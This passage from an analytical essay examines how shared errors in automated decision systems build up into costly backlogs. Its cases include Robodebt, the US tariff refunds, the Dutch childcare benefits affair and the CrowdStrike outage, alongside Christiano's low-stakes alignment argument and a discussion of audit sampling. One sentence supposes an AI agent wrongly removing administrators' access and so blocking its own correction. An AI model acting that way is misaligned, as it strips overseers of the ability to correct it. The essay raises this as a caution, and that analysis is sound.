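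With a complete list, the same turn comes after 60 days. A manager who has only seen the model fail for a few days at a time, and has fully corrected each failure, could therefore badly misjudge the cost of a six-month fault. The cost can rise even more steeply if the office takes reviewers off its current work, as the pension department did, or if the harm to each person grows while they wait.

Batch reversal can reduce the work per case. Suppose that a programmer, a lawyer and a few caseworkers spend 300 hours writing and testing a rule that finds every claim with back wages, recalculates the income and pays the difference. For 52 wrong decisions this comes to almost six hours each, so correcting them by hand would be quicker. For 52,000 it comes to about 21 seconds each, and a larger backlog would reduce the time further. But the rule can only return what the office has on record, so Dana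 would get her £2,400 but no remedy for losing her flat, which the records don't show.

The crudest rule is to set aside everything that the model decided. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* considers what would happen if an American court did this to an agency that used AI to handle masses of claims. The ruling could affect millions of people, including many whose cases the flaw had not affected, and the agency might be unable to decide all their cases again while they waited. The paper suggests that courts might often do better to send the matter back to the agency and leave the decisions in force in the meantime. If the system had systematically refused eligible people, though, setting everything aside might be necessary. In the invented office, cancelling 2.6 million decisions would take a moment, but the staff would then face the same four years of work, since someone has to make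 each decision again.

In theory, the harm from a system that keeps learning can also grow more slowly than the number of its decisions. Paul Christiano's *Low stakes alignment* calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions, and only about average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. Let $h$ be the most that a single decision can cost, and $k$ the number of decisions that the system makes before retraining catches up with them. The goal is for the total loss over $T$ decisions, compared with a well-behaved system, to grow no faster than

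$$hk\sqrt{T}.$$

Making four times as many decisions would then at most double the loss. Christiano argues that ordinary retraining should come close to this if the training objective is right, although the known proof covers only systems simpler than neural networks.

This is a good argument for expecting mistakes to become rarer, and it also covers the harm done before the retraining, because $h$ includes it. An office will have difficulty choosing $h$, though. Christiano defines the cost of a decision given the state of the world at the time, and that state includes the queue. If the caseworkers are free, a wrong cancellation takes half an hour to fix and causes a few bad days. If 2.6 million files are waiting, the same cancellation can leave a family without a home. $h$ must be the larger figure for the bound to hold. An office that rates each decision separately would use the half hour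 and conclude that its stakes were low. Christiano also doesn't claim that low stakes mean safety, and describes how a situation could deteriorate in "a thousand tiny pieces" that humans can't understand.

### Similar arguments with other causes

Other writers have argued, for different reasons, that small decisions can add up to an outcome that people can't easily reverse. The best-known version comes from the economist Alfred Kahn. The passenger railway serving Ithaca, New York, was the only reliable way into town in all weathers, but it was slow and uncomfortable, so people went by car, bus or plane when they could. In May 1959 the company closed the line for lack of revenue, to the dismay of commuters. Kahn (1966) argued in *The tyranny of small decisions* that customers may never get to consider the large decision that their small ones produce. In a passage copied in Futility Closet's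 *A Closed Road* (2016), he imagines 100 consumers who each choose option x and together produce the market outcome X, which equals 100x. They might well have voted against X if asked.

*Environmental Degradation and the Tyranny of Small Decisions* (Odum, 1982) describes ecological damage that built up through many small decisions. Almost half of the marshland along the coasts of Connecticut and Massachusetts disappeared between 1950 and 1970, although nobody planned it. Landowners and local officials converted hundreds of small tracts one at a time. The Florida Everglades deteriorated in the same way, as drainage canals, roads and wells for Miami were added one by one. Odum wrote that it wasn't clear how the "decision" to degrade the Everglades could be reversed.

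In these cases, many people chose separately. Nobody in Ithaca made a mistake by taking the car on a fine day. In the benefits office, a single procedure produces all the decisions, and 52,000 of them are wrong by the office's own rules. One manager can also stop it, whereas stopping all the landowners of Connecticut would have required a new law. Odum hoped for planners who would look at the combined effect of small decisions. The office already has someone in that position, since whoever adopts the model decides for the whole class. Kahn's complaint still applies to how that person decides, because a manager may ask whether staff can undo one cancellation without considering whether they can undo 52,000.

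Path dependence is the idea that early choices can commit people to a course that becomes hard to leave. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, modelled technologies that improve as more people adopt them. Small random events may give one of them an early lead, which attracts more adopters and improves it further. The economy can end up locked in to a technology that isn't the most efficient and that ordinary taxes or subsidies can't easily dislodge. The encyclopaedia article *Path Dependence* uses railway gauges as an example, because a gauge is worth more to a railway when more connecting lines use it.

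In Arthur's model each choice changes the next one. The backlog doesn't depend on such influence, because the 2.6 million decisions would be just as hard to review if the ruling on Dana's claim, and every other ruling, had no effect on the rest. Path dependence is more useful for explaining the lock-in that can keep an office from giving up its AI model. *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (Shu and Wei, 2026) describes how organisations cut staff, redesign their displays around an AI system's output and let their procedures for exceptions decay. Lock-in can make the backlog worse, because the office may take longer to stop a faulty AI model and has fewer people left to review its decisions.

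Shu and Wei's main concern is with actions that are irreversible individually. If each of $N$ actions has a small probability $p$ of contributing to an irreversible loss, and the actions are independent, the probability of at least one such loss is

$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

If each action has a one-in-a-million chance of error, 20,000 actions carry a risk of about 2% that at least one goes wrong, and 2.6 million carry a risk of about 93%. Shu and Wei conclude that organisations often mistake a low error rate for a low overall risk. They recommend that AI systems have no authority over decisions that would be very costly to reverse, such as using military force or shutting down critical infrastructure.

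That boundary might not protect Dana. Shu and Wei's examples of irreversible decisions include binding adjudication, so they might want to keep some benefit rulings away from AI. But an office that judged each cancellation by the half hour it takes to correct would allow AI to make all of them. The formula gives the chance that a rare disaster happens at least once, but in the backlog argument no single decision is a disaster. The losses come from having too many ordinary mistakes to correct in time.

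Shared faults also change what a one-in-a-million probability of loss implies. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that the model has a hidden fault, and that with the fault each action has one chance in a thousand of causing an irreversible loss. Each action still has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a loss, and the expected number of losses in 2.6 million actions is still 2.6. But the probability of any loss falls to about 0.1%, and if losses do happen there will be around 2,600 of them. A long record without a loss would then be weak evidence that the office could cope if losses came.

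## How long a shared error runs before it is stopped

In the worked example, the office stopped its model after 130 working days, and that delay caused most of the damage. The example gave no reason for the delay, but in practice four things have to happen before the wrong decisions end. Somebody has to notice that some decisions are wrong, somebody has to establish that the mistakes have a common cause and aren't just the usual random errors, the people in charge have to accept this finding, and they have to stop the procedure. The *detection delay* is the time from the first wrong decision until the people in charge accept that there is a fault, and it doesn't include the further time needed to stop the procedure.

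In the invented office, a caseworker might correct one cancelled benefit in March and look no further. In May an analyst might notice that 40 of the corrected claims involved back wages. The director, who promised savings from the model, might then ask for a second opinion, and the supplier might need a week to switch the model off without losing the claims in progress. Any of these steps can take a day or a year. Getting much better at noticing mistakes helps little if the director spends a year on the second opinion.

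### Whether high volume speeds up detection

A model that makes more decisions also produces more evidence of its errors. A fault that harms 400 people a day should come to light sooner than one that harms four a week, so a larger number of people affected might shorten the delay and limit the backlog. Auditors who check a random sample of decisions can find faults without waiting for complaints.

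How many cases they must check depends on how small a change they want to detect. Suppose that 2% of the model's decisions are normally wrong, for all sorts of reasons, and a new fault raises this to 3%. The auditors accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when the rate is still 2%, and they want an 80% chance of raising the alarm when it has reached 3%. Statisticians call this a one-sided 5% test with 80% power. With $p_0$ as the old error rate and $p_1$ as the new one, the number of cases needed is approximately

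$$n=\left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}+0.842\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1-p_0}\right)^2,$$

where 1.645 and 0.842 are the values from the normal distribution that correspond to 5% and 80%. The result is about 1,400 cases. In a sample of that size, the auditors would expect to find 28 wrong decisions without the fault and 42 with it, and they would raise the alarm at about 37.

At 100 audits a day, this takes 14 working days, during which a model that makes 20,000 decisions a day makes 280,000. About 8,400 of them are wrong, 2,800 because of the new fault. The delay is twice the seven days within which the hypothetical office could have reviewed everything without a list. There is also a one-in-five chance that the auditors would miss the fault and have to keep sampling.

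The formula doesn't include the number of decisions the model makes. If the model made 40,000 a day, the auditors would still need 1,400 cases and 14 days, and by then it would have made 560,000 decisions. If the office also doubled the audits, the auditors would finish in seven days, but the model would again have made 280,000 decisions. If auditors check a fixed share $f$ of all decisions, the model makes $n/f$ decisions before they have enough cases, however fast it works. High volume can therefore shorten the delay without reducing the number of decisions staff have to reopen. The shorter delay still helps, because fewer correction windows will have closed.

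Large faults are much easier to detect. If the fault made half of all decisions wrong, the auditors would see it on the first day. Small faults also take more work after the alarm, because the sample shows only that the error rate has gone up. Of the 42 wrong decisions, about 14 come from the new fault and 28 are the usual mixture of errors. Someone has to read all 42 to work out what those 14 have in common.

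Checking more cases does not reveal an error when the auditor applies the same mistaken standard as the model. Suppose the office's manual tells staff to count back wages as regular income. An auditor who checks decisions against the manual will mark Dana's cancellation, and every one like it, as correct. The measured error rate stays at 2% whether the auditor checks 1,400 cases or all 2.6 million. To find the error, someone has to compare the decisions with something outside the procedure, such as the law or the claimant's actual earnings.

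### Appeals as an alarm

Appeals could catch errors that an auditor using the wrong manual would miss, because claimants know what they earned and have a reason to object when the office gets it wrong. But appeals are an unreliable way to detect a shared error, because few people appeal and officials settle each appeal separately.

In the example, the model made 400 wrong decisions a day. If 1% of the people affected appealed, the office would receive four appeals a day about this fault. If these were shared evenly among 200 caseworkers, each would get one every 50 working days, correct the mistake and close the file. After six months the staff would have corrected 520 mistakes, quite possibly without any of them suspecting a common cause.

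Figures on online platforms illustrate how hard it is to interpret the results of appeals. The European Union's Digital Services Act lets users challenge a decision to remove a post or suspend an account, first with the platform and then with an independent settlement body. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), platforms reversed almost 50 million, or 30%, of the 165 million decisions that users appealed to them in two years. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* adds up the platforms' own reports for the second half of 2025 and counts 45.3 million complaints, of which the platforms upheld 39.1% at least in part. TikTok, Meta and Google account for most of those complaints.

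Nobody can infer from this how often the platforms are wrong overall. People are probably more likely to appeal when they expect to win, so the error rate among decisions nobody appealed could be far below 30%. But many people will not have appealed wrongful removals, so the total number of mistakes is probably above 50 million.

An overall reversal rate can also hide a serious fault. If a fault affected 1% of the appealed decisions and made 90% of them wrong, the platform's reversal rate would rise from 30% to 30.6%, which hardly anyone would notice. But if staff sorted the appeals by the rule or model that made each decision, one group would stand out with a 90% reversal rate. With this many appeals, sorting them could give the platform a better warning than 1,400 audits. Somebody would have to look for patterns across cases, though, and the people who decide appeals usually have a different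 job.

Independent bodies get far fewer cases. In the first half of 2025 they reviewed just over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of those they closed, according to the European Commission. Courthouse News reports that one of these bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, received nearly 10,000 complaints in roughly its first ten months, but only about a third were within its remit. Even a ruling for the user may show little about the original decision. The Centre complains in its *Transparency Report* (2026) that platforms often don't send the disputed content. When they don't, it decides for the user by default, without seeing the post.

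When a high reversal rate is normal, officials may no longer take it as a warning. The Guardian's *Centrelink loses more than one third of debt cases appealed to tribunal* (2017) reports that people brought 2,699 appeals over debts to Centrelink, the Australian benefits agency, in the year to March 2017, and that the tribunal set aside 960 of the agency's decisions. Many of these appeals probably concerned debts that staff had raised in the old way, but that year the agency also started sending automated demands in bulk, under the scheme that Australians came to call Robodebt.

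### Robodebt

The Australian government ran Robodebt from about July 2015 to November 2019 to recover benefits overpaid to people who had under-reported their wages. The scheme shows what happens after one faulty procedure has made decisions about hundreds of thousands of people. It applied a fixed rule, with no machine learning, so it isn't evidence of how a learned model goes wrong.

Under Australian law, a person's benefit depended on what they earned in each fortnight, but the tax office could supply only the total each employer had paid over a longer period, often a year. The Department of Human Services, which ran Centrelink, divided this total evenly among the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. If the averaged figure was higher, the department asked the person to explain the difference. Anyone who couldn't, or didn't answer, received a demand for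 the supposed overpayment.

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the second half. She correctly reports that she has no income. Her earnings for the year are A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. Averaging makes it look as though she concealed A$1,000 in every fortnight she was unemployed and owes the government money. The invented model made a similar mistake with Dana.

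The automated system was much faster than the staff had been. According to an overview by the Royal Commission that investigated the scheme, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), compliance officers used to select about 20,000 suspicious files a year, contact the person concerned and, if necessary, ask the employer for details. From September 2016 the new system sent out 20,000 notices a week. The department left its compliance division's telephone number off the notices so that people would have to respond online. It asked about earnings from as long as five years before, although its own website had advised people to keep their payslips for six months.

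In trials in 2015, only about 40% of the people contacted responded. Some of the others had moved house or no longer checked their old Centrelink accounts, and the department treated their silence as a reason to use the averaged figure. By late January 2017, it had raised debts based on averaging against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had been through the online system.

In the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), Justice Jonathan Beach found that the government had unlawfully asserted debts of at least A$1.763 billion against about 433,000 people. It had recovered about A$751 million from some 381,000 of them, almost A$2,000 each on average, by taking money from later benefits, tax refunds and bank accounts. Some of these people had been overpaid, and when the department recalculated their debts from proper evidence, it sometimes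 arrived at the same amount or a larger one. But nobody could tell from averaged income alone which debts were real.

### From the first warning to the stop

Officials knew about the fault before the scheme started. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that averaging might be unlawful. The proposal that went to Cabinet in March 2015 left out averaging and claimed that the method of assessing income would not change. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that Mark Withnell, a manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officials while they were preparing the proposal.

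The public noticed within about three months of the full launch. In December 2016 and January 2017, newspapers and social media carried many accounts from people whose debts were demonstrably wrong, some of whom had first heard of them from a debt collector. The department paused the online system in January to fix problems. InDaily's *Govt robodebt legal advice ‘lame, unconvincing’* (2023) reports that on 10 January one of the department's lawyers, Mark Gladman, told a colleague that the arguments for averaging were "weak" and urged the department to get outside advice.

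Meanwhile, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the federal government, examined the scheme. In April 2017 he reported numerous technical problems, but was satisfied that the system's rules reflected the law and that it raised accurate debts from the information available. In effect, he had checked the debts against the department's own rules, which treated averaging as a valid way to work out income. Checking more debts the same way would have led him to the same conclusion.

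He had also asked about the law. The Department of Social Services gave him a new opinion from one of its own lawyers supporting averaging, and withheld the 2014 advice until he pressed for it. Its officials then told him, falsely, that the scheme had changed since that advice. The National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that Serena Wilson, a senior official there, had intentionally misled him. It also concluded that there wasn't enough admissible evidence to prove that she or Withnell had committed an offence.

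This audit might have been worse than no audit. The department resumed using the system after the Ombudsman's report, and for the next two years ministers cited the report against critics as proof that the scheme was lawful.

Appeals did identify the common cause quickly. The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that reviewed government decisions, had begun to question averaging in 2016. In March 2017 one of its members, the law professor Terry Carney, gave the first of five rulings that explained why these debts were unlawful. The Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission* records Bill Shorten telling Parliament that the tribunal had rejected averaging in 424 cases and that the previous government had appealed none of them. Shorten, a minister in the government that later set up the Royal Commission, was criticising political opponents, but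 he took the number from the Commission. That is about one ruling for every thousand people who received an unlawful debt.

The department obeyed each ruling only in the case it decided and kept averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal didn't publish its first-level rulings, so other claimants and their lawyers would have had trouble finding them. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that Elizabeth Bundy, who ran the department's internal reviews, admitted to the Royal Commission that she had never read a 2017 ruling that the debts weren't legally enforceable.

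Other staff were counting the debts that the tribunal set aside. An internal email about a third such debt has a subject line that adds "now there's a fourth!" It is listed as an exhibit beside the Robodebt Royal Commission's *Table of AAT1 Decisions relating to the Robodebt Scheme* (2023). People inside the department had therefore noticed the pattern, but this didn't lead to a change in the method. The commission's *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) recommends that the agency have a system for bringing significant tribunal rulings to the attention of senior officials, and that the tribunal's successor publish them.

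Persuading the people in charge took longest. In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz advised the Department of Social Services, in a draft, that the law didn't permit averaging. The department never had the advice finalised and didn't share it with Human Services. According to Lawyers Weekly's *Compromised in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report*, sharing it should have led Human Services to consult the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, earlier than it did. The Robodebt Royal Commission recommended giving officials three months to finalise draft advice or document why they won't.

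In 2019 Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court. Government lawyers advised in March that averaging couldn't establish a debt in her case. The department recalculated her debt to zero, hoping to end the case, rather than argue the point and let the court rule on it for everybody. InDaily's *Department ignored legal advice on robodebt* (2022) reports that the department dropped a claim for A$40,000 in this way, avoiding a hearing on whether averaging was legal. Masterton got a correct decision, but the scheme continued for months.

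The Solicitor-General finally advised in September 2019 that averaged income alone wasn't enough to establish a debt. The government then settled a second court case and, on 19 November 2019, announced that it would no longer raise debts on that basis.

| What had to happen | When it happened | Months after the full launch |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing wrong debts | December 2016, with widespread press reports | 3 |
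| Establishing the common cause | March 2017, with the first of Carney's rulings | 6 |
| Accepting the finding | September 2019, after the Solicitor-General's advice | 36 |
| Stopping | November 2019, with the minister's announcement | 38 |

Better sampling would barely have shortened these 38 months, because officials had the evidence they needed after about six months. The Royal Commission thought the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme at the beginning of 2017.

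Robodebt is an extreme case, and people remember it because it went on for so long. Most offices don't mislead the Ombudsman, and an honest one would probably have stopped much sooner. If the shared error came from a learned model, its common cause might take much longer to establish. Lawyers could condemn averaging after reading a description of the method, but nobody can find the line that misclassifies back wages by reading a neural network's weights. Managers might accept the error faster, though, because a defect in a supplier's model could be easier to admit than a policy of their own that breaks the law. Even so, a manager who has counted on the savings has a reason to doubt bad news about either, and the government had expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly from Robodebt.

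### Refunds and settlements

After the stop, the wrongly raised debts were still in force and the government still had the money it had collected. People with debts began a class action on the day of the minister's announcement. In May 2020 the Solicitor-General advised that the government was bound to lose on whether it had to return the money. The government then promised to refund everyone whose debt was based wholly or partly on averaging, and it cancelled the unpaid part of those debts.

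This batch reversal worked well for returning the money. The government had a record of who had paid what, so it didn't need to examine each person's true earnings. People received most of the refunds in late 2020, according to *Robodebt class action settlement*, a page by Services Australia, the agency that replaced Human Services. By then, some had been without the money for several years.

The government settled the class action in November 2020, and the court approved the settlement of about A$112 million in June 2021. The settlement went to people from whom the government had collected money. In September 2022, the agency paid them simple interest for each day they had been without that money, and divided the rest of the settlement in proportion to that interest. The formula suited a large group because it used only dates and amounts the agency already had, but it did not account for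 what had happened to people while they were being pursued.

The Royal Commission's hearings then brought out thousands of documents that the claimants' lawyers hadn't seen in 2021. These supported a more serious claim, that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. Two members of the class action applied to reopen the settlement, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay up to A$548.5 million more. Of this, A$475 million was for compensation, up to A$13.5 million for legal costs and up to A$60 million for administration. The Federal Court of Australia approved the agreement on 23 June 2026. SBS's *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* puts the scheme's total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion.

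Claimants can choose between a fixed payment and an individual assessment. People who paid money they didn't owe can claim A$1,750 without further proof. Those who paid nothing, or who owed at least as much as they paid, can claim A$1,000 if they show that the demand caused them some loss. Anyone who wants more has to describe the loss and supply evidence. An assessor can then award, for example, up to A$50,000 for a recognised psychiatric illness and up to A$20,000 for other distress that followed from a financial loss or physical harm.

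Justice Beach wrote that there were many documented cases of deaths connected with a Robodebt. The new settlement includes people who were close to someone who died, if the debt materially contributed to the death and they have suffered a psychiatric illness because of it. Two mothers whose sons had taken their own lives after receiving notices spoke at the hearing. The judge called the suffering the scheme had caused immeasurable and said no sum of money could be adequate.

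About 116,000 people had registered for the settlement by March 2026, and SBS reports about 125,000 at the time of its approval. Justice Beach put the registration rate at around 34.4%, which implies that between 337,000 and 363,000 people were eligible. Roughly two thirds of them will receive nothing from the settlement, and any compensation left over goes back to the government. Beach considered the rate neither impressively high nor troublingly low, and pointed out that a significant part of the group probably struggles with any kind of official procedure. Many of the same people would have struggled to answer the original letters or to appeal.

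The administration may cost up to A$60 million, or about A$500 for each person who registered. According to projections given to the court, the administrators will make the fixed payments by February 2027 and finish paying the individually assessed claims by the end of July 2028, more than eight and a half years after the government stopped the scheme.

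## How many past decisions can be reopened

The Australian government refunded most Robodebt payments within months, but its reversal capacity is low for claims that an assessor has to judge one by one, and it will need until 2028 to pay them. In the hypothetical benefits office, a staff of 200 could review 2,400 files a day by hand.

One objection is that nobody has to reopen these decisions by hand. A system that can make 20,000 decisions a day can presumably remake 20,000 a day, so the capacity to repair damage should grow with the capacity to cause it. The American tariff refunds of 2026 are good evidence for this view.

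### 53 million customs entries

In 2025 President Trump imposed tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which gives presidents special powers in an emergency. On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court held that the act doesn't authorise tariffs. No AI system was involved, but the tariffs resembled a decision class with a shared error, because one invalid policy had added a charge to every affected shipment. *Tariff Refund Mechanism Takes Shape After Supreme Court’s IEEPA Ruling* (Allen, Egan and colleagues) reports that more than 330,000 importers had paid about $166 billion on more than 53 million entries (customs records of shipments).

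The customs agency estimated that an employee would need five minutes to refund one entry. For 53,173,939 entries, this comes to 4,431,161 hours, according to Green Worldwide's *CBP Declaration Outlines Operational Hurdles in Processing IEEPA Tariff Refunds*. If the invented office's 200 caseworkers each did six useful hours a day, they would need about 14 years to do the same work.

The agency instead wrote a program called CAPE (Consolidated Administration and Processing of Entries) and added it to its import database. U.S. Customs and Border Protection (2026) told the court that the database already held every entry, because staff type in the few that arrive on paper. An importer uploads a list of entry numbers. The program checks the list, deletes the code for the unlawful tariff from each entry, and recalculates the duty as if the tariff had never existed. Staff can review the result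 before the agency adds up the importer's refunds, with interest, and sends the total to the Treasury for payment.

CAPE opened on 20 April, two months after the ruling. Lord (2026), the official in charge, reports in a sworn statement, *Declaration of Brandon Lord Responding to June 12, 2026 Court Order*, that the agency had finalised 15.92 million entries without the tariff by 29 June. Processing them by hand at five minutes each would have taken about 1.3 million hours. The agency had sent the Treasury $20.6 billion by 22 May, according to a filing by U.S. Customs and Border Protection, and $71.06 billion by the end of June. By 2 October the total was about $126 billion, according to Money Talks News' *Importers Have Been Refunded Most of $166 Billion in Unlawful Tariffs*. That is roughly three quarters of what the government collected, or a little less because the total includes interest.

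The latest count, in a filing of 26 October, is about 44 million entries and nearly $138 billion, according to National Law Review's *The Government Challenges Broad IEEPA Tariff Refunds*. It is higher because it covers all claims that have passed the program's checks, even if the importer hasn't been paid yet.

Unlike the benefits office, which had to open 50 files to find one mistake, the agency had no correct decisions to sift through, because the tariff was unlawful on every entry that carried its code. The program could also find the right amount easily by repeating the ordinary duty calculation without the tariff.

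### Entries and importers that the program missed

The first version of CAPE covered about 63% of the affected entries, according to an April bulletin by the accounting firm EY (2026). It left out entries on which something else was still unsettled. Some importers had told the agency that they would correct the declared value later, some had an open protest about the duty, and others had claimed duty refunds under a different scheme. Deleting the tariff code wouldn't have settled what these importers owed.

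A legal deadline excluded many more. The agency makes a final calculation of the duty, called liquidation, typically 314 days after goods arrive. It says it can revise that calculation for only 90 days afterward, and CAPE accepted entries only up to 80 days after liquidation. A typical shipment from early February 2025, when the first of these tariffs began, would have passed the 90-day limit in mid-March 2026, five weeks before CAPE opened. The records and the rule for correcting such an entry were the same as for any other, but the agency maintained that it no longer had the authority to correct it.

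Judge Richard Eaton of the Court of International Trade had ordered refunds for all importers, including those that never sued. The government appealed, arguing that for these older entries the court can order refunds only for companies that brought their own case. In the meantime, it opened a third phase of CAPE for importers that had sued, as National Law Review's *IEEPA Refund Litigation Continues as Importers Consider Individual CIT Filings* explains. Customs and Border Protection cleared nearly 16 million more entries in just over two weeks, according to Law360's *CBP Clears Nearly 16M Imports In 3rd Tariff Refund Phase*.

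That is about a million entries a day, so the program's speed was clearly not what had delayed these refunds. Nearly 7,000 importers have sued, about 2% of the total, and the entries cleared in those two weeks were about 30% of all affected entries. Many of the importers that sued were evidently big companies with lawyers. An importer that did not sue is still waiting for a court to decide whether it will get a refund, even if its goods are of the same age and type. In October Judge Eaton let the importers that hadn't sued proceed as a class, and in November their lawyers asked him to order automatic refunds for them.

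Importers and their customs brokers did most of the filing, which required them to prepare lists of entry numbers, get access to the agency's portal and register a bank account for electronic payment. In early March only 21,423 of 330,566 importers had set up electronic refunds, according to EY (2026). Of the 213,939 lists that arrived by 29 June, 30% failed the program's first checks, often because the importer's details didn't match, an entry number was wrong or the file was in the wrong format. Another 8,384 refunds were ready to send, but no bank account was registered to receive them.

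If each list took an importer or broker three hours, the lists submitted by June took about 640,000 hours. The agency didn't include this work in its estimate of the time it saved. It had counted the affected entries exactly, so it could presumably have produced most of the lists itself and asked importers only for their bank details. Claims let importers confirm who should receive the money, but they favour companies with staff to prepare them. Rogelberg (2026), in *Despite Trump administration’s efforts to limit tariff refunds*, reports that thousands of importers, including small businesses and people who had ordered goods online, were still unpaid in November because of technical errors, missing paperwork or a lack of legal help.

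The refunds go to whoever paid the customs agency, who often didn't bear the cost. A shop may have raised the price of a coat by $8 because of the tariff, but the customs database has no record of the customer who bought it. Shoppers have sued Costco, Amazon and other retailers for a share of the refunds, and Costco has promised to pass its refunds on through lower prices. Next year's customers will benefit from those prices, but they may not be the people who paid the higher ones.

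### The Dutch childcare benefits

The Dutch government has spent far longer reopening far fewer cases. Parents in the Netherlands can claim a childcare benefit, which the tax authority pays in advance and settles after the end of the year. For years, a parent who couldn't prove she had paid her full share of the fees could lose the whole year's benefit and have to repay tens of thousands of euros. Officials also wrongly treated many parents as fraudsters and often refused to let them repay in instalments. The country's highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing approach until October 2019. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee called the affair an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned the next month.

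An algorithm played a part, though not the main one. From 2013 the tax authority used a model trained on past cases to score applications for the risk of error, and staff examined the high-scoring ones by hand. One input was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, and the Dutch data protection authority later found the tax authority's use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. Officials also picked out parents by other means, such as investigating everyone who used a particular childcare agency. The scores affected who came under suspicion, but the rule and the officials who applied it turned a missing receipt into a debt of €20,000. Under a milder rule, a parent with a high score might have had to send in some paperwork and repay a few hundred euros.

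Anyone trying to correct these decisions soon runs out of useful records. Suppose the authority made a mother repay €24,000 for 2012. It can look up that amount, but to know whether the demand was wrong, and by how much, it also needs to know how many hours her children spent in childcare that year, what she paid, and what she earned. The childcare agency may have closed. If the demand was wrong, the authority still doesn't know whether she took out a high-interest loan, gave up her job because she could no longer afford childcare, or lost her home. Only she can tell it, and she may need to find letters and bank statements from ten years ago.

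The organisation that the government set up to compensate parents therefore works in steps. Staff first check briefly whether a parent is likely to be a victim, then assess all the years in question with her. A parent whose losses exceed the standard compensation can ask for more in a further procedure. Parents whose decisions came late could go to court and collect penalty payments, which gave the organisation more cases to handle.

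The government tried to speed this up in December 2020 by promising at least €30,000 to every parent it recognised as a victim. This is a form of batch reversal, since staff can pay the sum without working out how much each parent lost. Staff still have to decide who is a victim, and the promise added to that work because it encouraged more parents to apply. A parent wrongly charged €1,500 might not have applied to get it back, but had a strong reason to apply for €30,000.

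Early reports put the number of victims at about 26,000. By the deadline at the start of 2024, nearly 70,000 people had applied, and by 2025 the organisation had recognised somewhat more than 40,000 of them. The payment was one reason for the increase, but the affair was also in the news for months and the government widened the group that could claim. The increase doesn't prove that the payment was a mistake. Parents who had waited for years received money sooner than they would have after a full assessment, and some genuine victims might never have come forward for less. But the payment added to the number of applications, and the organisation had too few people to assess them.

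If we assume that a full assessment takes 40 hours of staff time, the 70,000 Dutch cases would take 2.8 million hours. That is nearly two thirds of the time the American customs agency had expected to need to process 53 million entries by hand.

Paying everyone who applied, without an assessment, would have saved the time. But at €30,000 each, paying the roughly 28,000 applicants who weren't recognised would have cost about €840 million, and an offer without any check would surely have attracted more people. The 2.8 million hours of assessment work would cost €168 million at €60 an hour. The assessments therefore probably save the government money, but parents have to wait for them.

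The government has budgeted about €11.3 billion for the recovery. The flat payments of €30,000 to some 42,000 parents account for only about €1.3 billion. The rest covers larger losses, the cancellation of debts, payments to children and former partners, help from local councils and the cost of running the scheme. The work was still going on in 2026, more than five years after the government promised the flat payments.

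### The CrowdStrike outage

Missing records or unclear rules can prevent a quick reversal, and so can a fault that keeps crashing the machines that need the fix. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers running its software. The update made the software look for a twenty-first value in a list of 20, which crashed the computer. When the computer restarted, it usually loaded the same file and crashed again. Microsoft estimated that the update affected about 8.5 million machines. The fault was an ordinary programming error unrelated to AI.

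CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. The affected computers were easy to identify because they showed a blue error screen, and the company published a fix within hours. A technician had to start each machine in a recovery mode, delete one file and restart it. This took a few minutes, or longer if the disk was encrypted and the technician had to find the key first.

Repairing 8.5 million machines at 15 minutes each takes about 2.1 million hours, which would have occupied a central team of 2,000 technicians for around 177 working days. CrowdStrike's chief executive reported that more than 97% of its Windows installations were back online by 25 July and about 99% by 29 July. These figures compare the number of installations online with the number before the update, so they don't show how many of the crashed machines had been repaired. But most organisations evidently recovered within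 days, because thousands of them had their own technicians working at the same time.

Delta Air Lines took longer to recover than its competitors and cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. It said that staff had to reset 40,000 servers by hand, but CrowdStrike and Microsoft disputed its explanation for the slow recovery. Whatever the reason, the same short repair on each machine disrupted a small firm for a morning and a large airline for about a week.

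The automated system that distributed the fault also distributed the correction, but most of the affected machines crashed before they could connect to the network and download it. Some did download it in time, and Microsoft advised customers with virtual machines in its cloud to keep restarting them, in some cases as many as 15 times. Someone had to fix the rest by hand, often in person.

An AI agent can similarly block the correction of its own mistake. If an agent that manages a company's accounts wrongly removes the administrators' access, they may be unable to run a program that restores it. This is one reason a permission change deserves more caution than its size suggests.

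### When automation can reverse itself

The objection that automation can repair what it broke is therefore right in some cases, and the differences among the three cases above help to predict which ones.

| What batch reversal needs | Tariff refunds | Dutch childcare benefits | CrowdStrike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records that identify the wrong cases | Yes, through the tariff code | Partly, so parents have to apply | Yes, the machines had crashed |
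| A rule that gives the right answer | Yes, recalculate without the tariff | No, it depends on each family's history | Yes, delete one file |
| A way to deliver the correction | Yes, once the importer has given bank details | Yes for money, but not for a lost home or job | Often only by hand |
| Legal authority to reopen the case | Disputed for older entries | Yes | Not an issue |

A program can redo any number of decisions if the right answer follows from stored records and a rule. If someone must first collect new facts from each person, the work again grows with the number of people.

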